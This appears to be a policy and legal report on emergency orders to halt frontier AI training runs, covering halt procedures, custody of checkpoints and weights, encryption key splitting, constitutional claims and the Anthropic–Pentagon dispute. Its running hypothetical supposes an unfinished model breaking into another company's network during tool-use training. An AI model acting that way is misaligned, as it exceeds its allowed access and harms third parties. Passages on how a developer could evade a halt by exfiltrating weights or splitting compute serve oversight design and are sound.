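| Power | Who decides | What must come first | Does it cover training? | Does it bind a compute provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as in June 2026 | Commerce | A letter | Only foreign nationals' access | If Commerce writes to it |
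| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | An incident that has already occurred | Doubtful | Only as a seller of finished models |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce | A determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | Probably, once it knows of the order |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | Proof of imminent catastrophic risk | Apparently not | No duty reported |

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act instead set a time limit on emergency powers, which would lapse after two months without the president's approval. Green-Lowe gives this figure in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, correcting a critic who had said six months. Two months is a long time in a 90-day run, but any limit forces someone to justify the halt again. The Center for AI Policy announced that its 2025 version added compensation for innocent parties. That could make officials more careful, and would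 make providers and developers less reluctant to comply.

In the Senate, Schiff's MONITOR Act would also let the government block dangerous models. Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks. The House's SAFE AI Act may matter sooner if Congress passes it. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, long before most of the act took effect. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office calls this "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

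### Carrying out a halt order

None of these bills specifies how a compute provider would receive and carry out an order to halt a training run, so the procedure below is a reconstruction. Suppose the start-up with 40,000 H100s is on day 50 of its run and has begun reinforcement learning. While practising tasks with software tools, the unfinished model breaks into another company's network. The regulator decides the run must stop.

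The regulator would normally give the developer the first chance to stop the run. The developer's engineers know which jobs belong to the run and can stop them cleanly, and Anthropic's response in June shows that a developer may comply with an order it considers wrong. The provider would get a copy of the order at the same time and would halt the run itself if it was still going after perhaps 30 minutes. If the regulator had reason to distrust the developer, it could go straight to the provider.

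The provider then must check that the order is genuine, just as it would with a notice revoking a licence. Email would be too easy to forge, so the regulator could sign each order cryptographically, and the provider could check the signature with a key it had received in advance. Each order could include a serial number and an expiry time so that nobody could reuse an old one. The provider could also call a duty officer on a number it already held. The regulator could require two officials to sign, so that one compromised account would not be enough to issue an order.

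If the check takes longer than expected, the provider could pause the run until the check is finished. Pausing 40,000 chips for an hour wastes about $200,000 of computing time. That loss is tolerable for a false alarm on a training cluster, but not on machines that serve the public.

Next, the provider works out what the order covers. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would have to identify the developer and the model, and describe the restrictions and the timetable. Since a provider sees accounts, not models, the order would also need to include the permit number, and the register would need to show which clusters the developer had assigned to that permit. A developer with several providers might split the run between them or keep a spare copy of the checkpoint with one of them, so the regulator would have to send the order to all of them at once.

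The order should also specify whether to slow the run or stop it. A provider can slow a run by lowering the power limit on every chip. It can also remove some of the chips, but because they all work in step, the job usually crashes and the developer has to restart it on the remaining ones. Slowing the run may be appropriate when the validity of a permit is in doubt, but it would do little in this example, since a model that is breaking into networks can still do so at half speed.

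To stop a run, the provider should first close the cluster's outgoing connections, which ends the intrusion and prevents anyone from copying the weights out. An engineer with a 100-gigabit connection could copy a trillion weights in under three minutes. The provider can then give the developer a few minutes to save a checkpoint inside the closed cluster before shutting down the job. Without that warning, the developer would lose all the work since its last checkpoint. What to do with the saved checkpoint is a separate decision.

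Confirming that a run has stopped is much easier than identifying one. Forty thousand H100s draw about 28 megawatts at full load and far less when idle, so the provider's power and activity readings would show within minutes whether the run had stopped. The provider would send the regulator these readings, along with the time and the machines affected. Its report would not show whether machines elsewhere had stopped, which is another reason to contact every provider at once.

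The order also has to include conditions for ending it. The FRONTIER Act would require these in each order, and the Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer had met them. The provider should restart service when it receives a signed release, or when the order expires without a renewal. Without a clear rule for restarting, a cautious provider might keep the machines off for weeks longer than the law required. The regulator could also allow a limited restart, for example without internet access.

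Somebody must pay for the chips while the training run is halted. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can last up to 45 days, which would cost $216 million at $5 per chip-hour. If the provider rented the cluster to another customer during the halt, the developer could not simply resume training once officials had admitted a mistake. A law could require the provider to hold the machines for a short period, perhaps two weeks, and make the government pay if the order turned out to be unjustified.

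### Acting quickly and making mistakes

Halting a training run quickly is valuable only when harm could also happen quickly. A developer training without a permit may take three months to finish, so the regulator can spend several days checking the facts. But a model that is attacking other companies' systems can do serious damage within an hour. Officials therefore need emergency powers for a small class of cases and can deal with most violations through the ordinary process.

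When officials do have to act on incomplete evidence, they can compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. A halt is worthwhile if

chance that the danger is real × harm prevented > chance that it is not × cost of the halt

Stopping 40,000 chips for one day costs $4.8 million. If the halt would certainly prevent a harm of $1 billion, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for property damage, it is justified when the chance of real danger is above about 0.5 per cent. A 45-day halt costs $216 million and requires a chance of about 18 per cent. These figures leave out the cost of delaying the developer's work, and officials can rarely estimate either probability well. Still, the figures support a law that lets officials order a very short pause on thin evidence but requires much more evidence to extend it. None of the proposals does quite this. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, although 45 days is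 long for a first order.

A mistaken shutdown does more harm when the same machines also provide services to the public, because those services stop too, and losing some of them could be dangerous. The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and it lists switching to a backup system or an earlier version of the model as one of the gradual measures. Either switch would take preparation. For example, a hospital cannot switch to an older model within minutes unless somebody has already tested it with the hospital's software.

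A compute provider usually can't tell who depends on a cluster. For example, a hospital may buy a scheduling program from a software company that pays a developer for access to a model running on the provider's chips. The provider knows only the developer, and the developer may know only the software company. An official who planned to shut down a large cluster would need to ask both the provider and the developer, and might not have time.

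A training permit could avoid most of this problem by requiring the developer to use a separate cluster for the run, with no public services on it. The provider could then stop the run without affecting anyone outside the company. This would cost developers money, because they save by moving chips between training and inference as demand changes. A cheaper rule would let training and inference share a site but require developers to label each group of machines and tell the provider whenever its use changed. A dishonest developer could put a few public services on its training machines to make officials hesitate, so the permit would need to prohibit that too.

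## Who holds the checkpoints and weights after a halt?

When a compute provider halts a training run, the unfinished model is still on the provider's disks. If the developer has its own copy of the latest checkpoint, along with its code and training data, it may resume training elsewhere.

Other American providers would see the revoked permit on the register, but the developer could go to a foreign provider or buy chips. The remaining work might also fall below the compute threshold. If a regulator halts a 90-day run of 2 × 10^26 operations on day 50, only 8.9 × 10^25 operations remain. A new provider that counts only its own chip-hours would see a job below the 10^26 threshold and have no reason to ask for a permit.

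### What the disks contain

According to *FastPersist* (2024), a paper on saving checkpoints faster, a checkpoint includes the weights, the state of the optimizer, the training program's place in the data and the schedule for the size of each adjustment. The optimizer calculates how far to move each weight. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps running averages of each weight's recent corrections and of their squares, so that it can take larger steps where the corrections agree.

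These averages take up more space than the model itself. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 bytes for each parameter, or weight. Two bytes hold the 16-bit weight that the chips compute with. The other 12 hold a more precise copy of the weight and the two averages, at four bytes each. A trillion-parameter model therefore has a checkpoint of about 14 terabytes, and the 16-bit weights take up two terabytes of that.

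A custody rule that took the optimizer's data but left the developer the weights would achieve little, because the developer could still run the model as it stands and could probably resume training. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes the optimizer's data as essential for restarting successfully, but *LLMTailor* (2026) describes the effect of leaving it out as large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes, which sounds more like a setback than a barrier. Developers routinely begin fine-tuning from weights alone and let the optimizer build up new averages.

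A checkpoint is usually split across many files because each chip saves its own share of the model, and the storage may also hold many earlier checkpoints. If an order covered only the latest checkpoint, the developer could resume from one saved, say, six hours earlier and lose only that much work. The order should also cover the logs, which investigators need to reconstruct what the model did.

### Runs that expect to be interrupted

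Interruptions are routine in large training runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the training run for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which used up to 16,000 H100 chips, stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, about once every 2.8 hours. Maintenance and other planned work caused 47 of the stops, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused most of the rest. Meta still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training, and its engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

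*TrainMover* (2024) describes the standard recovery method, in which the operator stops the job, replaces the faulty machines with spares and restarts from the latest checkpoint. Meta used 8,192 chips for one stage of a training run and 16,384 for others, so a developer does not need an identical cluster to continue.

If a provider cuts the power and turns the machines back on an hour later, the developer's software may restart the job automatically. This makes a brief halt much less harmful than it sounds, but it also means the provider cannot rely on cutting the power to enforce one. The provider has to block the account's access to the chips until it receives a signed release.

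### An orderly stop and a power cut

Large training systems can save to several places at once. In Han and colleagues' proposed design, each machine keeps recent changes in its own memory, copies them to a neighbour's memory, and less often sends complete checkpoints to remote storage. If one machine fails, the job can recover quickly from the neighbour. If the whole rack loses power, both memory copies are erased and only what has reached remote storage remains.

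In an orderly stop, once the provider has closed the cluster's outgoing connections, it and the developer could save the latest work roughly as follows:

1. The provider locks all existing checkpoints so that nobody can delete or overwrite them.
2. The developer's program finishes the current adjustment, so that every chip holds its share of the same version of the model.
3. Each chip writes its share to remote storage, and the program confirms that none is missing.
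4. The provider records a hash of every file.
5. The provider blocks the job from restarting, shuts the machines down in stages and closes the developer's access to the storage.

Saving a checkpoint can be quick. Meta's storage system could take in two terabytes a second, enough to save 14 terabytes in seven seconds. The provider generally depends on the developer's program to do the saving, because that program contains the information about how the checkpoint's pieces fit together. A training permit could require the developer to prepare a save command that works on a few minutes' notice.

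Locking the old checkpoints comes first because a hostile developer could delete them in the few minutes available. The developer could also save a false final checkpoint, in which case the older ones would be the best evidence.

Shutting down in stages protects the electricity supply. Meta found that when tens of thousands of chips started or stopped together, a data centre's power use could change instantly by tens of megawatts, "stretching the limits of the power grid".

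Cutting the power is faster than closing the outgoing connections, but it can destroy evidence. If the unfinished model has just broken into another company's network, the records of what it did may exist only in the machines' memory. Closing the connections leaves those records intact. Cutting the power makes sense mainly when the provider cannot close the connections or no longer trusts the software that controls them.

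### What a stop costs

Suppose the developer is training on 50,000 chips and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. A sudden stop loses 15 minutes of work on average, so the cost is

50,000 chips × 0.25 hours × price per chip-hour

In November 2026, SpaceX was seeking a new tenant for a cluster of this size, about 50,000 H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory), because Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease. The asking price was about $5 per chip-hour, with delivery in early 2027, according to a SemiAnalysis report covered in 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. At that price, a sudden stop would waste $62,500 on average, and each idle day would cost $6 million.

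Prices vary with the chip and the contract. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a range of $2.10 to $2.70 for H100s rented under contract in April 2026. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists higher prices for short reservations and is due for an update in October 2026.

| Price used for 50,000 chips | Per chip-hour | Average loss from a sudden stop | Cost of each idle day |
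|---|---|---|---|
| H100 under contract, April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $26,000–34,000 | $2.5–3.2 million |
| SpaceX's H200 offer | $5 | $62,500 | $6.0 million |
| AWS H100, most US regions | $5.19 | $65,000 | $6.2 million |
| AWS B200, most US regions | $12.36 | $154,000 | $14.8 million |

The length of a halt affects its cost far more than the work lost when it begins. Whatever the price of compute, one idle day costs as much as 96 sudden stops. *TrainMover* estimates that ordinary interruptions already waste $86,000 a day on a 16,000-chip job, so the work lost in one abrupt halt is a minor expense. A customer with an AWS reservation would already have paid for the idle time, since AWS charges the reservation fee in advance.

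Keeping the checkpoint costs far less than keeping the chips idle. Storing its 14 terabytes costs roughly $300 a month at ordinary cloud-storage prices, yet by day 50 it has taken $300 million of computing to produce, at a rental price of $5 per chip-hour. In a long investigation, the provider could therefore rent the chips to someone else and keep the files. If the developer won its case, it would have to wait for another cluster, but it could resume training from the checkpoint.

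### Five ways to hold the files

The AI Kill Switch Act leaves open who should hold the checkpoints and weights after a halt. Lawmakers could choose among at least five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Risk of theft | Value as evidence | Can officials undo it? | Who can resume training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps everything | No new copies | Weak, since the developer can alter or delete files | Yes | The developer, wherever it finds chips |
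| The provider freezes the storage | No new copies, but the provider may be a competitor | Good, if someone can decrypt the files | Yes, within minutes | Nobody, unless the developer has another copy |
| A third party holds the files in escrow | One more place to attack | Good, and independent of the provider | Yes, within hours | The developer, after the third party releases them |
| The government takes a copy | One more copy, in an attractive target | Best for official testing | Only partly, because officials have had the model | The government, and the developer if it keeps the original |
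| Everyone deletes the files | Lowest, if no hidden copy exists | Nearly none | No | Nobody, without starting again |

Letting the developer keep the checkpoints and weights suits a minor fault, such as a permit that expired last week, because the developer wants to resume lawfully and has little reason to flee. It is a poor choice if the developer deliberately trained without permission, because it has already shown that it will ignore the rules.

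In an emergency, freezing the provider's storage is probably the best first step. It needs no transfer and creates no new copy, and the provider can reverse it as soon as officials admit a mistake. It works only if the developer has not already copied the model elsewhere. Over a 100-gigabit connection, copying the full 14 terabytes would take about 19 minutes. If the permit limited the cluster's outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second, it would take 13 days, and the weights alone would take nearly two days. Such a limit would be inconvenient for a developer that moves data between sites, but it would make a freeze much more effective. The provider's traffic records would also show whether the developer had made a large transfer.

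Freezing achieves much less when the developer owns the data centre. Google could lock its own AI team's files, but a regulator would be relying on Google not to unlock them. Escrow suits this case better. Software companies have long deposited their source code with independent agents, who release it to customers if the company goes bankrupt. An AI escrow agent could hold a checkpoint in the same way and release it when the order ended. However, an agent that served every frontier developer might eventually hold several of the world's most valuable models, which would make it an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. A developer with its own data centre would also have to give up its own copies, and inspectors would struggle to confirm that it had.

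A government copy would let official experts test the model without depending on the developer. It would also let the government run the model or continue training it, and returning the files would not prove that officials had kept no copy. Officials could avoid most of this risk by testing the frozen model where it is. Two terabytes of weights fit in the memory of about 25 H100s, so investigators might need a few dozen of the 50,000 chips, on a network without outside connections. The provider could return the rest to normal use. Tests that need a lot of computing or specialised government equipment would be harder this way.

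Regulators have required companies to delete models before. In 2021, for example, the Federal Trade Commission investigated Everalbum, a photo-storage company, and reached a settlement that required it to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. In an emergency, however, deletion would destroy months of work and evidence that might justify the halt or clear the developer. A regulator could reasonably order deletion after a final ruling that a model was too dangerous to keep. Even then, an inspector could confirm that particular disks were empty, but not that nobody had a copy elsewhere.

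### When the provider cannot read the files

Cloud companies normally encrypt stored files, and many large customers control the keys. Some keep the keys on equipment the provider can't access. When the training program needs a checkpoint, it gets the key from the customer's equipment, decrypts the files and loads them into the chips' memory. If the provider shuts the machines down, the decrypted copy in memory is lost, and the provider has only 14 terabytes of encrypted data that it can't read without the key.

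A compute provider can freeze a developer's encrypted checkpoints and weights even when only the developer holds the key. Neither company can then use the files alone, because the provider can't decrypt them and the developer can't access them. This protects the developer from a provider that sells competing models, and protects everyone from a thief who breaks into only one of the two companies.

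The arrangement works much less well for an investigator. The provider can use hashes to show that nobody has changed the encrypted files, but not that the files contain the model. The developer could have saved meaningless data under the right file names. It could also destroy the key, which would have the same effect as deleting the checkpoint, so a duty to preserve the files needs to cover the keys too.

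A court could order a company to hand over its key, and companies, unlike individuals, have no constitutional privilege against incriminating themselves. Such an order works against a company that obeys American courts, but does little against one whose key is on a server abroad and whose managers have left the country.

Splitting the key in advance would give investigators another route. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a secret so that any two of three holders can recover it, while one alone learns nothing. Suppose the key is the number 7. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

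y = 7 + 3x

It gives the developer the point (1, 10), the regulator (2, 13) and an independent escrow agent (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which meets the vertical axis at 7. A line through only one of the points could meet the axis at any value. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, which ensures that one share reveals nothing.

Applied to a halted run, the three shares could work like this:

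- The developer and the regulator combine theirs to restart the run once the order ends.
- The regulator and the escrow agent combine theirs if a court allows an inspection and the developer refuses to help.
- The developer and the escrow agent combine theirs if a court cancels the order and the regulator will not cooperate.

The provider would keep the encrypted checkpoint. The escrow agent would hold only one share of the decryption key, a short number that would be useless to a thief without a second share and the encrypted files. This seems clearly better than sending the agent the whole model.

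These shares would be impractical for ordinary training, because every restart would require two organisations and Llama 3's training stopped unexpectedly about eight times a day. The developer could instead use its own key during the run, and the cluster could encrypt the final checkpoint with a shared public key when a halt order arrived. The matching private key would exist only in shares. Older checkpoints would still open with the developer's own key, so the provider would have to keep them locked or re-encrypt them during the shutdown.

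Even when the key is split, whoever combines the two shares has the complete key and could save it, unless the shares are combined inside protected hardware. A more serious problem is that a developer that copied the readable weights before the halt doesn't need the key to the provider's copy.

### What contracts and the law require

Heim and colleagues want providers to protect customers' models from theft. After a halt, a provider might also have to withhold a model from the customer that developed it, and ordinary cloud contracts are poorly suited to that.

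Amazon's standard customer agreement in 2025 let the company suspend an account while the customer continued to owe fees. After an ordinary termination, Amazon promised not to delete the customer's content for 30 days, and the customer could retrieve it in that time if it had paid its bills. The promise did not apply if Amazon had ended the contract for cause or to comply with a government request. Microsoft's standard terms gave customers 90 days after a subscription ended to extract their data, which Microsoft then deleted within another 90 days.

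Under these terms, a provider that followed the usual retrieval rules could hand the checkpoint to the developer during the halt, while one that terminated the contract could delete the files before the investigation ended. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can last 45 days, and Amazon's promise covered only 30. Frontier developers negotiate their own contracts, which may differ and are mostly secret. A halt statute would need to override both the retrieval and deletion rules and specify who pays for storage if the developer goes bankrupt.

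The preservation duty in the US House text of the AI Kill Switch Act covers a system's "model weights and telemetry". The bill does not define telemetry, but the term presumably means the system's operating records. The duty falls on the developer, even if a compute provider stores all the files.

The bill does not specify how long the files must be kept, where they must be stored, or who may hold the keys. A developer could apparently comply by keeping the weights in its own office, where it could also continue to train them unless the order forbade it. "Model weights" may not cover the optimizer's data or earlier checkpoints, so a developer could argue that it needed to save only two of the 14 terabytes. The Secretary could subpoena documents, but the bill does not specify whether a model counts as a document.

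Older laws fill a few of these gaps. Under the Stored Communications Act, officials can tell a company that offers computing services to the public to preserve records and other evidence it already holds. The duty lasts 90 days, and officials can renew it for another 90 while they seek a court order. They use this power mainly in criminal investigations, and its use on a halted training run is untested. The company only has to preserve the data, so the customer could keep using its own copy. Under another federal law, anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, which should discourage a developer from deleting its checkpoints.

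A developer would probably claim its weights as a trade secret. They fit the usual definition well, since their value depends on competitors not having them and the company works hard to keep them secret. Copyright is a less certain basis because a computer process produces the weights. The provider's ownership of the disks gives it no right to the model stored on them. Giving the files to an escrow agent should not end trade secret protection if the agent has a duty of confidentiality.

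A developer's trade-secret claim is strongest when the government holds a copy of the weights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government may owe compensation for taking them. Monsanto had given regulators data about a pesticide. The court found that Monsanto could have a claim for data it submitted when the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted later, knowing that the law allowed officials to use and disclose it.

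A legislature that wants officials to be able to inspect or copy a halted model should therefore say so in the training permit, before the developer starts the run. The developer could still object that the condition was unreasonable, but would find it harder to claim that it had expected complete secrecy. The Kill Switch Act takes one precaution by exempting non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests. That would prevent competitors from getting a submitted model through such a request, but it would not stop a hacker or an official who wanted to use the model for something else.

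## What rights would a refused or halted developer have?

A developer that loses access to compute may have a claim against the provider, the government or both. The US Constitution restricts the government but not private companies. If Amazon drops a customer on its own initiative, the customer must rely on its contract and ordinary commercial law. If Amazon acts because a statute or an official requires it, the customer can also argue that the government searched its data without a warrant, punished its speech or took away its licence without a fair hearing.

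### When a provider's monitoring becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. A private company can search its customers' files and pass on what it finds without violating the amendment. But if the company searches mainly to help the government, a court may treat it as a government agent, and the search must then meet the same standards as a police search. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, applies this rule to compute providers.

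The Supreme Court has set no clear test for when a company's search counts as a government search, so appeals courts use their own. Some ask whether the government knew about the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to further its own ends. For others, it is enough that the government compelled the search.

The nearest precedents concern online platforms that scan for images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires platforms to report such images when they find them but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent, because no statute required it to scan. Courts have also required little proof of a business motive. In one case, Facebook needed only to state an independent business purpose.

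Lu concludes that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would not have made providers government agents, because they would have had to report only the foreign training runs they already knew about. A law requiring them to inspect training data would be much more likely to make them government agents. There is no public sign that the leading providers examine what their customers train, so a provider that began doing so after a new law could hardly claim that it was acting for its own business reasons.

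Readings that a provider already collects for billing and maintenance are a safer basis for monitoring. But if the provider fed them into a classifier only because a regulator required it, the provider might well look like a government agent. The developer would then have to show that the readings were private, which is difficult.

Without a warrant, officials are not allowed to search further than the private company already has. This makes automatic alarms a problem, because appeals courts disagree about whether police may open a file that software has flagged but no employee has looked at. If a classifier flagged a training run and officials examined the data without a warrant, they could be breaking the law in some parts of the country. An employee could review the data first, but the more of this work a provider does for the regulator, the more it resembles a government agent.

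### Usage figures, encrypted files and consent

People generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied this rule to the telephone numbers a person dials, which the phone company records for its own business, but distinguished them from the conversation. Lu expects courts to treat the number of chips a customer rents and the hours it uses them like dialled numbers, so a regulator could probably obtain them without a warrant.

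Encrypted files are more like the conversation, or the contents of a locked briefcase, because the customer has deliberately kept everyone out, including the provider. The Supreme Court has also become more protective of digital data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that people can have a privacy interest in the location records their phone companies keep, partly because it is hard to live without a phone.

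The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption creates no such right. In his view, decrypting a message is like translating one from a foreign language, and the Fourth Amendment has never stopped the government from understanding a text it lawfully holds. Lu answers that anyone can learn a language, but nobody can guess a good encryption key. Lu seems right about encryption, but courts have not settled the question for data in the cloud.

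The government could also argue that frontier training is a closely regulated business, which officials may sometimes inspect without a warrant. But in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court counted only four such industries (liquor, guns, mining and car junkyards) and refused to add hotels. It also held that hotels must have a chance to object before handing their guest records to the police. A compute provider could demand the same chance before handing over its customer records, even if its customers have no privacy right in them.

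A developer can give up its privacy by consenting to a search, but courts disagree about whether accepting a provider's terms of service counts as consent. One court found that a user of Microsoft's file storage had consented to scanning by accepting terms that allowed it. In *United States v. Warshak*, an appeals court held that an email customer kept his privacy even though the terms gave the provider some access. Another court looked at how clearly the terms warned that the provider would help the police. Lu doubts that the standard terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google would establish consent, because they leave customers in control of their data and do not announce monitoring for law enforcement.

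A frontier developer is in a weaker position than an ordinary user to object to inspections, because its lawyers negotiate the contract and it can't plausibly claim that nobody read the inspection clause. The government could also make consent to inspections a condition of the training permit. A court might doubt that such consent was voluntary, though, since a developer that refused could not lawfully train.

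### The free-speech claims

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts usually accept a duty to disclose commercial information if the information is purely factual and uncontroversial and the duty is not too burdensome. A duty to report that a customer used 40,000 chips for 90 days would almost certainly qualify. A court might require a much stronger justification for making providers report whether a customer's model could help with a cyberattack, because that is an opinion, and one of the kind they are least competent to give.

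Lu argues that the government also could not make providers build a way around their own encryption. The question came up in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled it. Lu reasons that computer code can be a form of speech, and that a provider forced to build a backdoor would contradict its public promises of privacy. A general backdoor would expose every customer's data to find a few dangerous training runs, and a determined developer could defeat it by adding its own encryption.

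Critics reply that code that only performs a task is not speech. Courts do distinguish functional code from expressive code, and the best-known decision that code is speech, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, has no force because the court withdrew it. Lu's free-speech argument against backdoors therefore looks less secure than the privacy argument. A regulator could partly avoid both arguments by asking a court to order the developer to decrypt its own files.

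Developers could also use *Bernstein* to challenge a rule that required a licence to release model weights, because the judges in that case objected to a rule that required a licence before anyone could publish encryption code abroad. The argument is harder to make about a training run, because running a cluster does not publish anything.

### Notice, reasons and a hearing

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must follow a fair procedure before it deprives a person or company of liberty or property. Courts decide how much procedure is fair by weighing the company's interest, the risk of a mistake, how much extra steps would reduce that risk, and the burden those steps would place on the government.

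In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied these principles to Hesai, a sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Nine days later, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) relied on that decision in a case that Anthropic had brought. The government must normally notify the company, disclose its unclassified evidence and allow at least a written reply before it acts, but a real emergency, such as the risk that a suspected terrorist group will move its money, can justify acting first.

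The right procedure depends on what the government is doing. A first-time applicant has the weakest claim, because courts mostly protect licences that a developer already holds or is legally entitled to. If the statute lets officials refuse anyone they distrust, an applicant may have almost no right to a hearing. That right would be much stronger if officials had to license everyone who met published criteria. The statute also needs a deadline for decisions, because leaving an application unanswered has the same effect as refusing it.

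A developer that holds a licence or permit should normally get a hearing before the government revokes it. In an emergency halt, officials could act at once and hold the hearing soon afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court let New York suspend a racehorse trainer before a hearing, but required a prompt one afterwards. A prompt hearing can still be slow by the standards of AI training. In 1988 the court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a suspended bank president, as long as the whole training run in the earlier examples. A statute authorising halts should therefore set its own deadlines, perhaps 24 hours for a reply and a week for a decision by someone independent.

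Giving the developer reasons matters because it often understands the technology better than the officials do. The Pentagon mainly feared that Anthropic could switch off or alter its Claude model during a military operation. Evidence in the California case showed that Anthropic had no such access, and Judge Rita Lin found that the company could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding. The June directive on Fable 5 also came without details. Calling the developer's engineers an hour before each order might have improved both decisions at little risk.

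A developer that wins in court may still be left without an effective remedy. Hesai won on procedure, but the court left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered. Compensation is even harder to get, because the government is immune from many claims for damages, and in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month building ban around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. A developer that lost 45 days to a mistaken halt would probably get nothing unless the statute provided for compensation.

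The main proposals differ mostly in when a developer can object. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer would get a hearing in front of a judge before an order takes effect. The AI Kill Switch Act allows an appeal only once the order is in force. The FRONTIER Act's July text requires full written findings only for longer orders. Under the U.S. Senate bill S. 5616, a refused developer would have appealed to the Commerce Secretary, who runs the department that refused it. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 model act also provides for compensation. There are no reports yet of how a developer could appeal under the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act.

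### The provider's own risks

A provider that stops a lawful run may be in breach of contract. Contract law generally excuses a company that breaks a contract because a government order requires it to, and cloud contracts often cap damages, but neither protection clearly helps a provider that misread the register or acted on a forged notice. A provider that fails to stop an unlawful run may face a penalty.

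Suppose a provider receives a halt order for a customer with 40,000 chips and can't tell whether it is valid. It would owe the customer $4.8 million a day, the rental price, for wrongly stopping the run. It should stop the run if

chance that the order is valid × daily fine > chance that it is not × $4.8 million

| Rule | When the provider stops the run |
|---|---|
| Fine of $1 million a day, as in S. 5616 | If it thinks the order is at least 83% likely to be valid |
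| Fine of $10 million a day, as in the FRONTIER Act | If it thinks the order is at least 32% likely to be valid |
| The larger fine, with complete immunity for stopping | Whenever there is any chance that the order is valid |
| The larger fine, with immunity only if it verifies the order | After it has checked the signature and called the regulator |

Real providers would also consider their reputation and future business, but the pattern should hold. A safe harbour, a legal rule that protects companies from liability if they follow set steps, lets providers obey orders at little legal risk. Without conditions, it also encourages them to obey forged or plainly unlawful orders. The last rule in the table is better because it protects the provider only for work it is competent to do.

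Congress has protected companies from this kind of liability before. Banks have a safe harbour when they report suspicious customers, and the Defense Production Act shields companies that obey an order under it, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A similar clause for compute would prevent the developer from recovering its losses from the provider, so it would be fair only if the developer could recover them from the government.

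Monitoring customers could also put a provider in breach of contract. Lu notes that Amazon promises not to access customers' content without their consent and to disclose it only when the law or a binding order requires it. Microsoft says it answers only valid legal demands and builds no backdoors. A provider could break these promises by looking at a customer's files at an official's informal request, but not by waiting for a court order. A safe harbour should protect providers that comply with binding orders, but not those that act on informal requests.

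### Anthropic's case against the Pentagon

The main recent evidence on political misuse comes from a contract dispute. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude but prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and it refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no supplier to the military could have "any commercial activity" with it.

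As written, that ban covered compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so they would have had to choose between their military contracts and renting chips to Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban. Amazon was still offering Anthropic's models in June, but Hegseth had used a social media post to try to impose roughly the kind of restriction that a regulator could formally order under a licensing law.

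The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Lawfare explains that a company excluded under the 2018 law can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dating from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 supply-chain law |
| Emergency ruling | Blocked the government's measures on 26 March | Declined on 8 April to suspend the exclusion |
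| Main ruling | For Anthropic on 27 August | For the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Position in November | Government's appeal against the March ruling paused, at last report | Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company due process. It also held that the designation went beyond the 2010 law, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system. The evidence of bad faith was unusually strong. Hegseth had publicly attacked the company's "arrogance", and the official who wrote the risk assessment was also negotiating Anthropic's contract. A day after the formal designation, that official told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

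The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. It refused to suspend the exclusion, comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. As MeriTalk described it in April, the split meant Anthropic could work with other agencies but not on Pentagon contracts. In September the majority found that Hegseth had not violated the statute or the Constitution.

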